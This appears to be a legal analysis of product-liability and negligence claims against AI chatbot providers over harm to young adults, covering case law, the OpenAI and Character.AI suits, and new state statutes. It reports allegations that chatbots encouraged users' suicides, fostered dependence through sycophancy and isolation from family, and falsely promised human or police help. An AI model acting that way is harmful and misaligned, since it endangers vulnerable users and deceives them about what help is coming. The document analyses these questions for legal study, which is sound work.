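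The consumer-expectation test asks whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or foreseeable way. Few people would expect a homework assistant to encourage suicide. But in Soule v. General Motors (1994), the court limited this test to products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience. A provider will argue that language models are too technical for that, but the user can answer that jurors need no expertise to recognise a reply that encourages suicide.

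Under the risk-benefit test, the user first shows that the design caused her injury. The company then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, considering how serious and likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and how much that design would have cost and reduced the product's usefulness. This shift in the burden of proof helps users because the company has the test results and the records of its decisions. If a provider could have made its characters drop their role whenever someone mentioned suicide, for example, it would have to show that the drawbacks of those interruptions, including for a novelist who was only working on a sad scene, outweighed the added safety.

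A product may also be defective because it lacks a warning. In California, the maker must warn of risks that were known or scientifically knowable when it supplied the product. This claim may be easier to make for conversations in 2026 than in 2023, because research trials and case reports on dependence and delusions have appeared in between. A notice that a chatbot "can make mistakes" does not warn users that they may become attached to it. In *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*, Boies Schiller Flexner expects failure-to-warn claims to matter more against AI companies than they have against social media companies.

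In Garcia, the missing warning was to a parent, who alleged that she would have stopped her son from using the app if she had known the risks. The defendants replied that she had not described any habit of reading warnings or monitoring his use of technology, but Conway did not require her to. Goldman asks whether a mother who did not use the app herself would ever have seen a warning in it. A 20-year-old user would have to show that she herself would have heeded a warning.

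### Causation

California courts ask whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, though it need not be the only one. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* points out that many influences contribute to a suicide, so each case will depend on its own facts.

Population studies would help a claimant only if the effects were large, because she has to show that causation is more likely than not. In the earlier hypothetical about first episodes of psychosis, heavy users aged 18 to 25 had 1.5 times the risk of similar non-users, so only a third of their cases were excess cases. If nothing else were known about a heavy user, the chance that the chatbot caused her episode would be one in three. The risk would have to more than double for that chance to exceed one half. A federal appeals court used this reasoning in 1995 when it applied California law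 in a case about a morning sickness drug. If the effect is smaller, a user needs evidence about herself, such as chat logs in which a passing worry becomes a fixed belief over several weeks.

Suicide raises a further problem. Courts traditionally treated it as a deliberate act that broke the chain between an earlier wrong and the death. The rule has exceptions, some of which a California appeal court explained in Tate v. Canonica (1960):

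- If carelessness caused a mental condition that produced an uncontrollable impulse, the defendant can be liable. If the person could still control the impulse, the chain is broken.
- If the defendant meant to cause serious distress, and this was a substantial factor in the suicide, it doesn't matter whether the person could have resisted.
- If the defendant had a duty to prevent the suicide, as a psychiatric hospital does, it cannot escape liability because the event it should have guarded against took place.

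The first exception best fits a user whose chatbot helped to make him delusional. It fits poorly when a user had been depressed for years and calmly discussed her suicide plan, because the provider could use her calm messages as proof of a deliberate choice. Her lawyers would do better to establish a duty to prevent suicide, as in Nguyen, because that duty would bring her within the third exception. Conway addressed suicide only in her ruling on duty and did not decide whether it broke the chain of causation.

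### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided, so people defamed by a user's post on Facebook generally cannot sue Facebook. A chatbot's replies come from the provider's own model, so the law fits them poorly. Boies Schiller Flexner notes that Section 230 has not played a central part in the individual injury suits against AI companies, and Conway did not rule on it.

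The other recent signs point the same way. In *Bouck*, a federal court in California held that a platform's generative AI tools could make it a "creator" of unlawful content, though Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) stresses that the ruling is early and binds no other court. According to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026), lawyers who reviewed recent decisions also see courts becoming more reluctant to apply Section 230 to generative AI when companies seek early dismissal.

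A provider has a better argument against liability when another user wrote the character. On Character.AI, that user might have used the character's description to instruct it to be possessive. Garcia alleged that even these characters rely mainly on the company's programming and training data. If so, the other user's description would be only part of the cause.

### The First Amendment

The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech, is a more serious obstacle. AEI explains that if it fully protects a chatbot's words, most negligence claims would probably fail unless the words met the narrow legal test for incitement. That test generally requires speech to be both intended and likely to produce immediate lawless action, and companies rarely intend that.

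Conway accepted that Character Technologies could defend its users' right to receive speech, but at that stage she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants had compared the app to video games and social media, which the Supreme Court protects, but Conway found that they had not explained how it was similar in the relevant ways. She also drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a person makes an expressive choice when a company leaves its decisions to a language model.

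Goldman replies that stringing words together is the literal definition of speech, and that Barrett's musings are not law. Another critic, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, warns that without protection a government could dictate what chatbots tell people about gender or marriage. These are strong arguments that chatbot output is speech, but they do not show that every injury claim must fail, since the law has always allowed some claims over words. In July 2026, for example, a Delaware judge let the conservative activist Robby Starbuck continue a defamation suit against Google over false statements by its chatbot (Claims Journal, 2026).

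California has precedents on both sides. In McCollum v. CBS (1988), the parents of a 19-year-old who had died by suicide sued the singer Ozzy Osbourne and his record company over a song. An appeal court held that the First Amendment protected the song and that the death had not been foreseeable. But Osbourne sang the same words to everyone and knew nothing about this listener, whereas a chatbot responds to one person, sometimes just after she has described a suicide plan. That is closer to the radio contest in Weirum, where the station responded to events as they happened and the court rejected a First Amendment defence.

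Claimants can also base their case on design. On June 9, 2026, a California judge refused to overturn the social media verdict, finding substantial evidence that Instagram's features had harmed the claimant "regardless of any of the content". She also held that the First Amendment did not bar liability for such features. Meta expects to win on appeal. This reasoning will help chatbot users less than it may seem, because it is hard to describe how a companion harmed someone without quoting it, whereas an endless feed can keep a teenager awake whatever the posts are about. Notifications, missing age checks and messages that delay a goodbye are the easiest features to challenge this way, though such messages also consist of words.

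### The rest of the Garcia ruling

Conway also ruled on claims that receive less attention, and the boy's age was important to several of them.

| Claim or issue | Ruling | How it would apply to an adult |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of a Florida law on simulated sexual activity online | Could continue | The law protects only victims under 16 |
| Deceptive trade practices, because characters insisted they were human | Could continue | Garcia alleged that her son lacked the maturity to know the character was not real |
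| Unjust enrichment from his subscription and data | Could continue | Garcia cancelled any contract he had made as a minor |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress on his mother | Dismissed | No difference, since the conduct was not directed at her and she was not present |
| Google's liability as a supplier of components and for assisting Character Technologies | Could continue | No difference |
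| Whether the court had power over the two founders | Left open for 90 days while Garcia gathered evidence | No difference |

Rinkerman's summary lists the court's jurisdiction over the founders as established, but Conway had only given Garcia time to look for evidence to support it. She also deferred deciding whether the output was speech, whether the app was in fact defective and whether it had caused the death.

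None of those questions got an answer in this case. The defendants asked for permission to appeal the speech question straight away (FIRE, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*), but the court refused (McWaters and Stubblefield). The case later settled (TechFreedom, *Why the First Amendment Protects AI*, 2026), so no appeal court reviewed Conway's reasoning. The speech question has since come up again in a federal suit over the suicide of a Gemini user, whose family argues that the chatbot's output is "not speech at all" (MLex, *Google can't hide behind First Amendment in suicide case, US plaintiffs argue*, 2026).

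### Terms of service and the user's own fault

Providers' terms often limit damages and send disputes to private arbitration instead of court. An arbitration clause usually binds an adult who clicks "accept." In California, a minor can cancel most contracts, including one with such a clause. If an adult user dies, the clause generally does not bind relatives who bring their own wrongful death claim, because they never agreed to it.

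Terms that exclude liability altogether are weaker. California courts often enforce waivers of ordinary negligence for recreational activities, such as the form a customer signs at a climbing gym, but they do not enforce waivers of gross negligence. A seller cannot use its standard terms to escape strict liability for an injury. Since January 2026, California law has barred AI developers from using the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

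A user's own carelessness reduces her damages but does not defeat her claim. If a jury sets the loss at $2 million and finds the user 30% at fault, she receives $1.4 million. The provider might argue that she ignored helpline messages or got around a safeguard by pretending to write fiction. Jurors judge an adult's conduct against that of a reasonably careful adult, and a minor's against that of a reasonably careful child of the same age, intelligence and experience.

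### The same chats at 16 and at 20

Suppose two Californians, one aged 16 and the other 20, have identical conversations with a character on a companion app. Both gave their true dates of birth and accepted the terms. Over four months the character becomes a devoted boyfriend and asks each user to keep the relationship secret. One night each writes that she plans to end her life. The provider's software flags the message and displays a helpline number, but the character stays in role and tells her that it understands. Each attempts suicide, survives with a lasting injury, and then sues.

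| Step | Aged 16 | Aged 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty not to make the danger worse | Applies | Applies equally |
| Duty to step in and help | Uncertain, but her age strengthens the case | Uncertain, with Nally against her and Regents and Nguyen in her favour |
| Breach | Reasonable care might include parental controls, a ban on romantic role-play and an alert to a parent | Reasonable care might include breaking off the role-play and offering to contact someone she has chosen |
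| Defective design | The benefits of romantic role-play for children are hard to defend | The provider can point to adults who want it |
| Failure to warn | A warning could have reached her parents | She has to show that she would have heeded it |
| Causation | Same test, though jurors may doubt that she made a free choice | Same test, with more room to argue that she did |
| Section 230 | No difference | No difference |
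| First Amendment | States have more power to restrict sexual material | Sexual material that is lawful for adults has more protection |
| Terms of service | She can usually cancel them | An arbitration clause probably binds her |
| Her own fault | Judged against a careful 16-year-old | Judged against a careful adult |
| Time limit | Her 20th birthday, since the two years start when she turns 18 | Two years after the injury |

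The strongest part of the 20-year-old's claim concerns what the character wrote after she stated her plan. The danger did not depend on her age, and neither did the obvious precaution of stopping the role-play. Her claim is weakest if she argues that the provider should have alerted someone else. Calling her parents without her consent would have intruded on her privacy and might have discouraged her from seeking help, so a jury could reasonably find that the provider was right not to call. A provider that had never given her the chance to name someone to contact would be harder to excuse.

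The 16-year-old has fewer advantages than one might expect. She is too old for the Florida law on sexual activity that helped Garcia, and California's law against deliberately encouraging suicide covers victims of any age. According to Spill's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, the families of a 17-year-old and of adults aged 23, 26 and 48 all rely on the California law. They all face the difficulty of showing that the company acted deliberately, because a company that sold a badly designed chatbot did not necessarily mean to encourage suicide.

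If the 16-year-old had said she was 20 when she signed up, the differences in breach would also shrink, unless the provider had reason to doubt her stated age.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union has settled by legislation some of the questions that American judges are deciding case by case. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The directive can also cover an older chatbot if an update substantially changes the product.

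| Question | California | Revised EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Is software a product? | Disputed | Yes, including AI systems and software that people use online |
| Does psychological harm count? | Often, though it is harder to claim without physical injury | Yes, if it is medically recognised |
| Who proves the defect? | The company has to justify its design under the risk-benefit test | The claimant, but courts can presume a defect if the company withholds evidence or the technology makes proof excessively difficult |
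| Can terms of service exclude liability? | Not strict liability | No |
| Does the user's own fault count? | Yes, it reduces damages | Yes, it can reduce or remove liability |

The directive has no age limit. It defines a defective product as one that lacks the safety people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider the specific needs of the group the product is intended for. A 20-year-old could argue that an app marketed to lonely students has to be safe for them. She would not need to prove a special relationship or carelessness, but she would have to show that the defect caused her injury. In some cases, a presumption would help her do so.

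A provider could also raise a version of the argument about design and content against her by comparing its chatbot's replies to the text of an e-book. The directive's preamble states that information, such as the content of e-books and media files, is not a product. The comparison is weak because the directive expressly covers AI systems, whose purpose is to produce output, but the EU's courts have not yet ruled on it.

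## What do the lawsuits over young adults allege, and where do they stand?

The best-documented chatbot suits over young adults are against OpenAI, and none is known to have reached trial. Most of the detail comes from complaints, in which the plaintiffs' lawyers set out what they hope to prove. The lawyers quote the most damaging messages, perhaps 20 out of several thousand.

### Zane Shamblin

Zane Shamblin died by suicide in July 2025 at age 23, two months after finishing a master's degree in business at Texas A&M University. His parents, Kirk and Alicia, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in Los Angeles that November. *Shamblin v. OpenAI Amended Complaint* (2026) describes his use of ChatGPT over almost two years.

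He started using ChatGPT in October 2023 for computer science coursework. When he asked it "How's it going" that November, it replied that it was a computer program and had no feelings. In January 2024 he mentioned that he tended to overthink and had been putting off finding a therapist, and ChatGPT encouraged him to see one. By the end of 2024, his parents allege, it was writing to him in slang, saving details of his life for later conversations and behaving like a friend.

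Zane's health worsened over the same months. At Christmas 2024 he no longer wanted to go to the gym with his father. He told his doctor he was having a hard time, and the doctor prescribed antidepressants. In July 2025 Zane wrote to ChatGPT that he had been using AI apps from 11 a.m. to 3 a.m. every day.

His parents also allege that ChatGPT turned him against them. After graduating, he told ChatGPT that he had panicked when his mother phoned about some job openings, because he wondered what he had done wrong. ChatGPT answered as though he had grown up afraid of his family's judgement. According to his parents, he had written nothing in earlier chats to suggest that.

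Earlier in July, when Zane wrote about not wanting to exist, ChatGPT told him that a trained person was taking over the conversation (Deseret News, 2025). His parents allege that nobody took over. On his last night, he talked to ChatGPT for more than four hours. His parents allege that it praised his preparations and repeatedly asked whether he was ready. NBC Palm Springs' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Claim ChatGPT Encouraged Their Son’s Suicide* (2025) reports that CNN reviewed more than 70 pages of messages from those hours and found that ChatGPT offered a crisis line only after at least four hours.

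The parents connect his death to several features of GPT-4o, the model he was using by then.

| Alleged fault | How his parents say it affected him |
|---|---|
| Stored memory | ChatGPT used personal details from earlier chats to build intimacy |
| Humanlike manner | He came to treat it as his closest friend |
| Sycophancy | It reassured him and agreed with his darkest thoughts |
| No effective response to a crisis | It kept talking, and the promised person never came |
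| No warning | He knew a lot about technology and would have noticed one |

The plaintiffs argue that safer designs were available. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) lists some of their suggestions, including ending conversations about self-harm and providing a reliable way to bring in human help.

The suit makes nine claims. Some are claims that any injured user might bring, alleging product liability and negligence over ChatGPT's design and lack of warnings. A wrongful death claim seeks compensation for the family's own loss, and a survival claim continues the case Zane could have brought himself. The parents also accuse OpenAI of unfair competition, arguing that ChatGPT in effect practised psychotherapy without a licence.

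Two further claims borrow from criminal law. One accuses OpenAI of deliberately encouraging a suicide, and the other accuses it of involuntary manslaughter. The parents are the first plaintiffs to accuse OpenAI of manslaughter, according to *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, a page by Tech Justice Law, one of the groups representing the family. To win that claim, the parents would have to prove extreme carelessness but not intent. It is a civil claim, so nobody would go to prison if they won.

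CNN's review is good evidence that ChatGPT wrote the messages, but not of why Zane died. The complaint contains facts that OpenAI could use. In August 2023, two months before his first recorded chat, Zane told his parents that he had once considered suicide in high school. He also used other AI products, and his figure of 16 hours a day covers all of them. Depression might have led him to withdraw and talk to chatbots more, rather than the other way round. His parents' case is stronger on the last night because, whatever had made him ill, ChatGPT was by then replying to someone who had stated his plan.

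### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI called Zane's death heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the suit. It added that it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm the conversation and guide people towards help in the real world.

The company gave a fuller defence in November 2025, in its formal answer to the suit over Adam Raine, who died by suicide in April 2025 at 16. It denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It said that he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also argued that he had broken its terms of use by getting around safeguards and by using ChatGPT without a parent's consent.

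Of OpenAI's defences, only the argument about consent depends on the user's age. OpenAI could raise the others against the Shamblins, and lawyers for the families expect it to use the same defences in all the cases. The number of times ChatGPT suggested seeking help is relevant, but it does not rebut the allegation that ChatGPT also encouraged suicide. A jury would need to see the order of the messages, because a hundred referrals over several months might matter little if the replies began to encourage suicide in the final hours.

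Zane's contract with OpenAI could also weaken his parents' case, because he was an adult with a paid subscription. His parents say that they never agreed to any terms and that any agreement with their son was too unfair to enforce.

### Other suits over young adults

Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, also died by suicide in July 2025. Her mother, Kristie Carrier, who lives in New Brunswick, sued in San Francisco in June 2026. *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes both chatbot replies that her mother considers appropriate and ones she considers dangerous.

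| Date | What Alice wrote about | ChatGPT's reply, according to the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | How to deal with suicidal thoughts | Suggested a trusted person, a helpline, therapy and a safety plan |
| January 2025 | Wanting to hurt herself after a break-up | Encouraged her to seek human contact |
| April 2025 | A quarrel with her girlfriend's mother | Took Alice's side |
| June 2025 | Thinking about how to end her life | Offered to be the person who would sit with her |
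| July 2025, hours before her death | Feeling that there was no way out | Told her that it would probably feel the same in her place |

When Alice said she did not want to call a crisis line, ChatGPT agreed and told her such lines could feel dangerous. Her mother alleges that OpenAI never alerted the family or a crisis service.

Like the Shamblins, Kristie Carrier blames a rushed launch. She alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into a week before it released GPT-4o in May 2024. Yet by her own account, ChatGPT's replies remained appropriate for the rest of that year, and the reply in January 2025 was still mostly sound. The later changes she describes fit better with when the replies worsened. They include expanded chat memory and an April 2025 update that OpenAI soon withdrew because it made ChatGPT too agreeable. Alice's conversations had also become longer and more personal,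 and OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could be less reliable in long conversations.

Alice was diagnosed with borderline personality disorder in high school. People with this disorder have a much higher risk of suicide, so OpenAI could argue that she might have died without ChatGPT. Her mother says Alice knew she was talking to software but felt the connection was real, so a notice that ChatGPT is not a person would probably not have helped her, though a warning about attachment might have.

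Joshua Enneking, from Florida, died by suicide in August 2025, and his mother, Karen, sued that November. He was 26, according to a press release from her lawyers carried by AM 920 The Answer. In a later court filing, the same lawyers gave his age as 26 on one page and 32 on another, probably because another plaintiff was 32. At 26, he was just above the usual upper limit for young adulthood.

Enneking's mother alleges that ChatGPT told her son it would report any detailed and imminent suicide plan so that the police could intervene. According to Tech Justice Law's *Enneking v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, he spent hours on his last day giving ChatGPT the details of his plan, and nobody came. That same month, OpenAI said publicly that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

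This may be the strongest allegation in any of the adult cases. A company with no duty to rescue someone can take on that duty by promising help that the person then relies on. OpenAI might argue that it never made the promise, because the model generated it. But the company chose to make the model available to people in crisis, and Enneking could not have known that the reply was false.

Darian DeCruise, a college student in Georgia, alleges in his lawsuit that ChatGPT convinced him that he was an oracle and pushed him into a psychotic episode. As a student he was probably a young adult, though the court order that lists his case does not give his age. Psychotic disorders often begin in young adulthood, which makes harm to someone like him foreseeable but also helps OpenAI argue that he might have become ill without ChatGPT.

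Samuel Nelson, a 19-year-old student at the University of California, Merced, died of an accidental drug overdose. His parents allege that GPT-4o acted as his "drug coach", according to Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use* (2026). They also accuse OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* reports. Their case depends less on emotional attachment than the others do, because dangerous medical advice can injure someone who regards ChatGPT as just a search engine.

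### Which allegations depend on age

The suits over minors make many of the same allegations. Adam Raine's parents say that ChatGPT began as a homework helper and became his confidant. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they allege that OpenAI could have stopped the dangerous conversations, as it already did when users asked for copyrighted material. If that is true, OpenAI could also have stopped Zane Shamblin's conversations.

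Amaurie Lacey, from Georgia, was 17 when he died by suicide. In a court filing, his father's lawyers list the same claims for him as for Enneking and for Joseph Ceccanti, who was 48. The lawyers evidently saw little legal difference between these cases, although jurors might feel more sympathy for a child.

Age matters most in the suit over Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His family allege that ChatGPT led him into philosophical conversations that persuaded him life was suffering and death was freedom. According to Tech Justice Law (2026), they argue in the complaint that developing minds are not equipped for such a product. Mathias had no history of mental illness, and police found no family or emotional cause, though they can easily miss something a teenager keeps to himself.

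In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026), his father says that the terms "eudaimonia" (an ancient Greek idea of living well) and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions. The count shows that the subject kept returning, but not that discussing it was dangerous. If a 23-year-old philosophy student had the same conversations, a court would probably be reluctant to call them a defect unless ChatGPT had gone on to encourage suicide. If the user were 15, a jury could more easily decide that the company should have kept the subject off limits or involved the user's parents.

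| Allegation or defence | Does it depend on age? |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT's design encouraged dependence | No, though the Raines add that its features made minors more vulnerable |
| OpenAI failed to stop dangerous conversations | No |
| ChatGPT falsely promised human help | No |
| OpenAI did not warn parents | Yes |
| The user was too immature for the subject | Yes |
| The user had no parental consent (OpenAI's defence) | Yes |

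The allegations that depend on the user's age are mostly about who should have supervised them, so lawyers in an adult's case have to focus on what ChatGPT wrote and what OpenAI did once it could tell the user was in danger.

### The coordinated California cases

Many of these suits are now part of one proceeding in San Francisco, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). A Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) brings similar suits from different California counties before one judge, who handles the shared evidence and legal arguments together. Unlike in a class action, each plaintiff keeps a separate claim and may need a separate trial. The lawyers who requested coordination expected to question at least 20 company employees, many of whom would otherwise have to testify repeatedly.

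San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) joined 12 cases on February 3. OpenAI supported the request. The Raine family opposed it, as did First County Bank, which represents the estate of a woman whose son killed her. The Raine case was the oldest, so the family may have feared that the newer cases would delay it.

The eight people in the lawyers' original request were aged 16, 17, 23, 26, 30, 32, 48 and 48. Only Zane Shamblin, 23, was between 18 and 25. Six were adults, so a remedy limited to children would leave them out. Because the lawyers selected these clients, their ages are weak evidence of who is most at risk.

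The proceeding now covers more than the original dozen suits, but its exact size is uncertain because new suits join at different times. By mid-October 2026, Tech Justice Law and its partner firms had filed about 16 complaints against OpenAI in California. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that many of these had already joined the proceeding and that the group expected four new ones to follow. The four include the Habib suit and suits by Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who say that ChatGPT caused their psychosis. The proceeding also includes suits filed by other firms, such as DeCruise's, so this group's complaints alone don't show its full size.

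As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether the claims are legally valid or set a trial date. The February order paused all 12 cases until a judge took charge of them, and during the pause OpenAI could not ask a court to dismiss them. The families may wait a long time. In California's social media cases, which went through a similar process, nearly two and a half years passed between the ruling that let the negligence claims continue and the first verdict.

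Coordination covers only California's state courts. A federal judge has refused to pause a related suit over the killing in the First County Bank case, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. The state and federal courts may therefore disagree about some of the same legal questions.

### Suits by the states

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in a court in their own state. They shared lawyers, and their complaints have long passages in common. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states mainly accuse OpenAI of deceiving the public by saying its products were safe when they were not. The states focus particularly on what OpenAI told parents, and they also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent.

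Much of the states' argument also applies to adults. The states object to OpenAI's general claims that ChatGPT is trustworthy and reliable, alleging that it has encouraged delusions, failed to discourage suicide and given dangerous medical advice. They also allege that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitation of human emotion to make users dependent.

Florida's Attorney General sued OpenAI in June, accusing it of deceptive and unfair trade practices. The alleged victims include minors, suicidal "vulnerable people" and professionals who were publicly humiliated. The suit also seeks to hold Altman personally liable. Texas sued in late October, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. Florida also describes the addicted users as minors, so a 20-year-old who spends all night talking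 to ChatGPT fits these two suits best as someone OpenAI misled, rather than someone who became addicted.

To win on deception, a state generally has to show that OpenAI misled consumers. It does not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, which is one of the hardest parts of a family's case. But penalties usually go to the state, so the Shamblins could get nothing even if Texas won. Adults might still benefit if a court ordered changes to the product. If the states settle for protections that apply only to teenagers, as they largely did in their August 2026 settlement with Meta, young adults will gain much less.

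### Character.AI's settlements and bankruptcy

In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Megan Garcia's suit over her 14-year-old son, along with suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. All the suits concerned minors, and the companies did not publish the terms. Because these cases did not go to trial, a young adult who sues now can cite only the early ruling in Garcia's case, not a verdict.

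Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The company estimated its assets and its debts at $50 million to $100 million each. Reuters' *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, to sell some assets to Disney* (2026) reports that Disney offered $20 million to license some of Character.AI's intellectual property, although other bidders could offer more. The company expected to finish selling its assets by early December and planned to close the service if nobody bought it.

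The company filed under Chapter 11 of the US bankruptcy code, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its business. The filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company. Injured users must submit their claims to the bankruptcy court by a deadline, and those who miss it may receive nothing. Lenders with security over the company's assets and the costs of the bankruptcy are paid first, and injured users usually share what remains with other ordinary creditors.

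If $20 million remained for ordinary creditors owed $80 million in total, each would receive 25 cents per dollar owed. A 20-year-old with a valid claim for $2 million would get $500,000, unless the company had insurance that covered her injury. A family still waiting for settlement money could face the same reduction. The buyer of the app would probably not have to pay these old claims, because bankruptcy courts can let a company sell its assets free of them.

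Claimants may do better by suing Google or the company's founders, because the bankruptcy filing does not automatically protect either. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled that a bankruptcy plan generally cannot cancel claims against such third parties unless the claimants agree. Suits by states can usually continue despite the bankruptcy. Kentucky and Pennsylvania had both sued Character.AI, but they will have to wait like other creditors to collect any penalties they win.

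A buyer of a chatbot business may also want its users' stored chats. Someone who told a character about her sexuality or a suicide attempt may not want another company to have that conversation. US bankruptcy law offers some protection. A bankrupt company whose privacy policy forbids the transfer of personal information usually needs the court's approval to sell that information, and an independent ombudsman can advise the court on privacy. But many privacy policies allow a transfer when the business is sold, which leaves users with much less protection.

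Deleting everything would protect privacy but could destroy evidence. A user who plans to sue will need her chats to show how the character behaved. Character.AI has to preserve records relevant to existing suits, but it may not know about a user who has not yet complained, so she would be wise to download a copy of her chats before the service changes hands or closes.

### The verdict against Meta and Google

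The closest thing to a chatbot trial is a social media trial that ended in March 2026. A Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, had negligently harmed a young woman's mental health, and awarded her $6 million. Meta asked the judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that the woman was addicted to other people's content rather than to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. The judge refused in June, and Meta expects to win on appeal.

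The woman was 20 at the time of the trial, but she had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, so the jury considered harm that began in childhood. It did not decide what a platform owes someone who first signs up at 19, as many chatbot users do.

Meta relies on Section 230 because users make most of what appears on Instagram. That defence fits ChatGPT's replies poorly, since OpenAI's own model writes them.

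Chatbot cases also differ from social media cases in the evidence available. To show how Instagram affected someone, lawyers may have to reconstruct years of scrolling through strangers' posts. Zane Shamblin's parents have his timestamped conversations with ChatGPT, which could help them show how that relationship developed. OpenAI can search the same conversations for messages urging him to get help.

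## Which duties do statutes and regulators impose, and which end at 18?

Courts are still working out what negligence law requires of chatbot providers, but legislatures have begun to write specific duties. A few protect users of every age, mainly the duties to disclose that a chatbot is not human and to refer anyone who writes about suicide to a crisis service. Rules on romance, flattery, memory and time spent usually protect only minors.

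| Law | In force | Chatbots covered | Duties to all users | Extra duties to minors | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | January 1, 2026 | Those able to meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Notice if users could think it human; suicide protocol; yearly reports from July 2027 | Three-hourly break reminders and limits on sexual content, until January 1, 2027 | Injured users can sue |
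| California, Adam's Law | January 1, 2027, but mostly July 1 | The same | Age check, or child protections for everyone | Time limits, parental controls and 14 restricted behaviours | Public prosecutors; harmed children can sue |
| New York, Article 47 | November 5, 2025 | Those designed to simulate a lasting relationship | Notice at the start and every three hours; suicide protocol | None | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day |
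| New York, Article 48 | January 1, 2027 | Nearly all conversational AI | None after an age check | 12 banned features | Attorney general, up to $25,000 per violation |
| Washington, HB 2225 | January 1, 2027 | Companion chatbots | Notice at the start and every three hours; suicide protocol | Hourly notices; limits on sexual content and on manipulation that prolongs use | Attorney general and injured users |
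| EU, AI Act | Bans February 2025; notice August 2026 | AI systems in general | No harmful manipulation; notice that it is AI, unless obvious | Ban on exploiting vulnerability due to age, which also protects older people | National authorities, up to €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| UK, Online Safety Act | March 2025; child duties July 2025 | Those that let users share content or that search the web, among others | Reduce illegal content | Shield children from pornography and from content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders | Ofcom, up to £18 million or 10% of revenue |
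| Australia, industry codes | March 2026 | Companion chatbots, among other services | Few specific to companions | Keep sexual and self-harm material from minors, using age checks | eSafety Commissioner, up to A$49.5 million |
| China, interim measures | July 15, 2026 | Services that imitate human personality and emotion | Reminders and intervention in dependence (as drafted) | A minors' mode and guardian controls (as drafted) | Internet regulator and other agencies |

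### Notices and crisis protocols

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies to any AI system that can meet "a user's social needs" and maintain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help. People use ChatGPT for much more than that, so the law probably covers it even though OpenAI doesn't sell it as a companion.

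Under SB 243, a provider must tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might be misled. The provider must also have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the provider must publish the protocol's details.

The law doesn't specify what should happen after the referral. In the earlier example of two users aged 16 and 20, the provider displayed a helpline number while the character stayed in role and told each user that it understood her plan. The provider could argue that it made the required referral. The 20-year-old could respond that the protocol is also supposed to prevent harmful replies. But because the law requires the provider to maintain a protocol, a court might decide that a single failure of a reasonable protocol did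 not violate the law.

If she proves that a violation injured her, she can recover the greater of her actual losses or $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees. A minor has the same claim. SB 243 leaves other legal duties intact, so she could also sue for negligence.

From July 2027, providers must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. The state's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish the data, but the law limits the reports to referral counts and descriptions of protocols, so they won't include users' ages or what happened to them. A rise in referrals could mean that more people were in distress or that a provider had made its detector more sensitive.

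New York's companion law, Article 47, defines AI companions more narrowly. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* covers only systems designed to simulate a lasting relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. It excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. OpenAI could argue that this excludes ChatGPT, the chatbot that most young American adults use.

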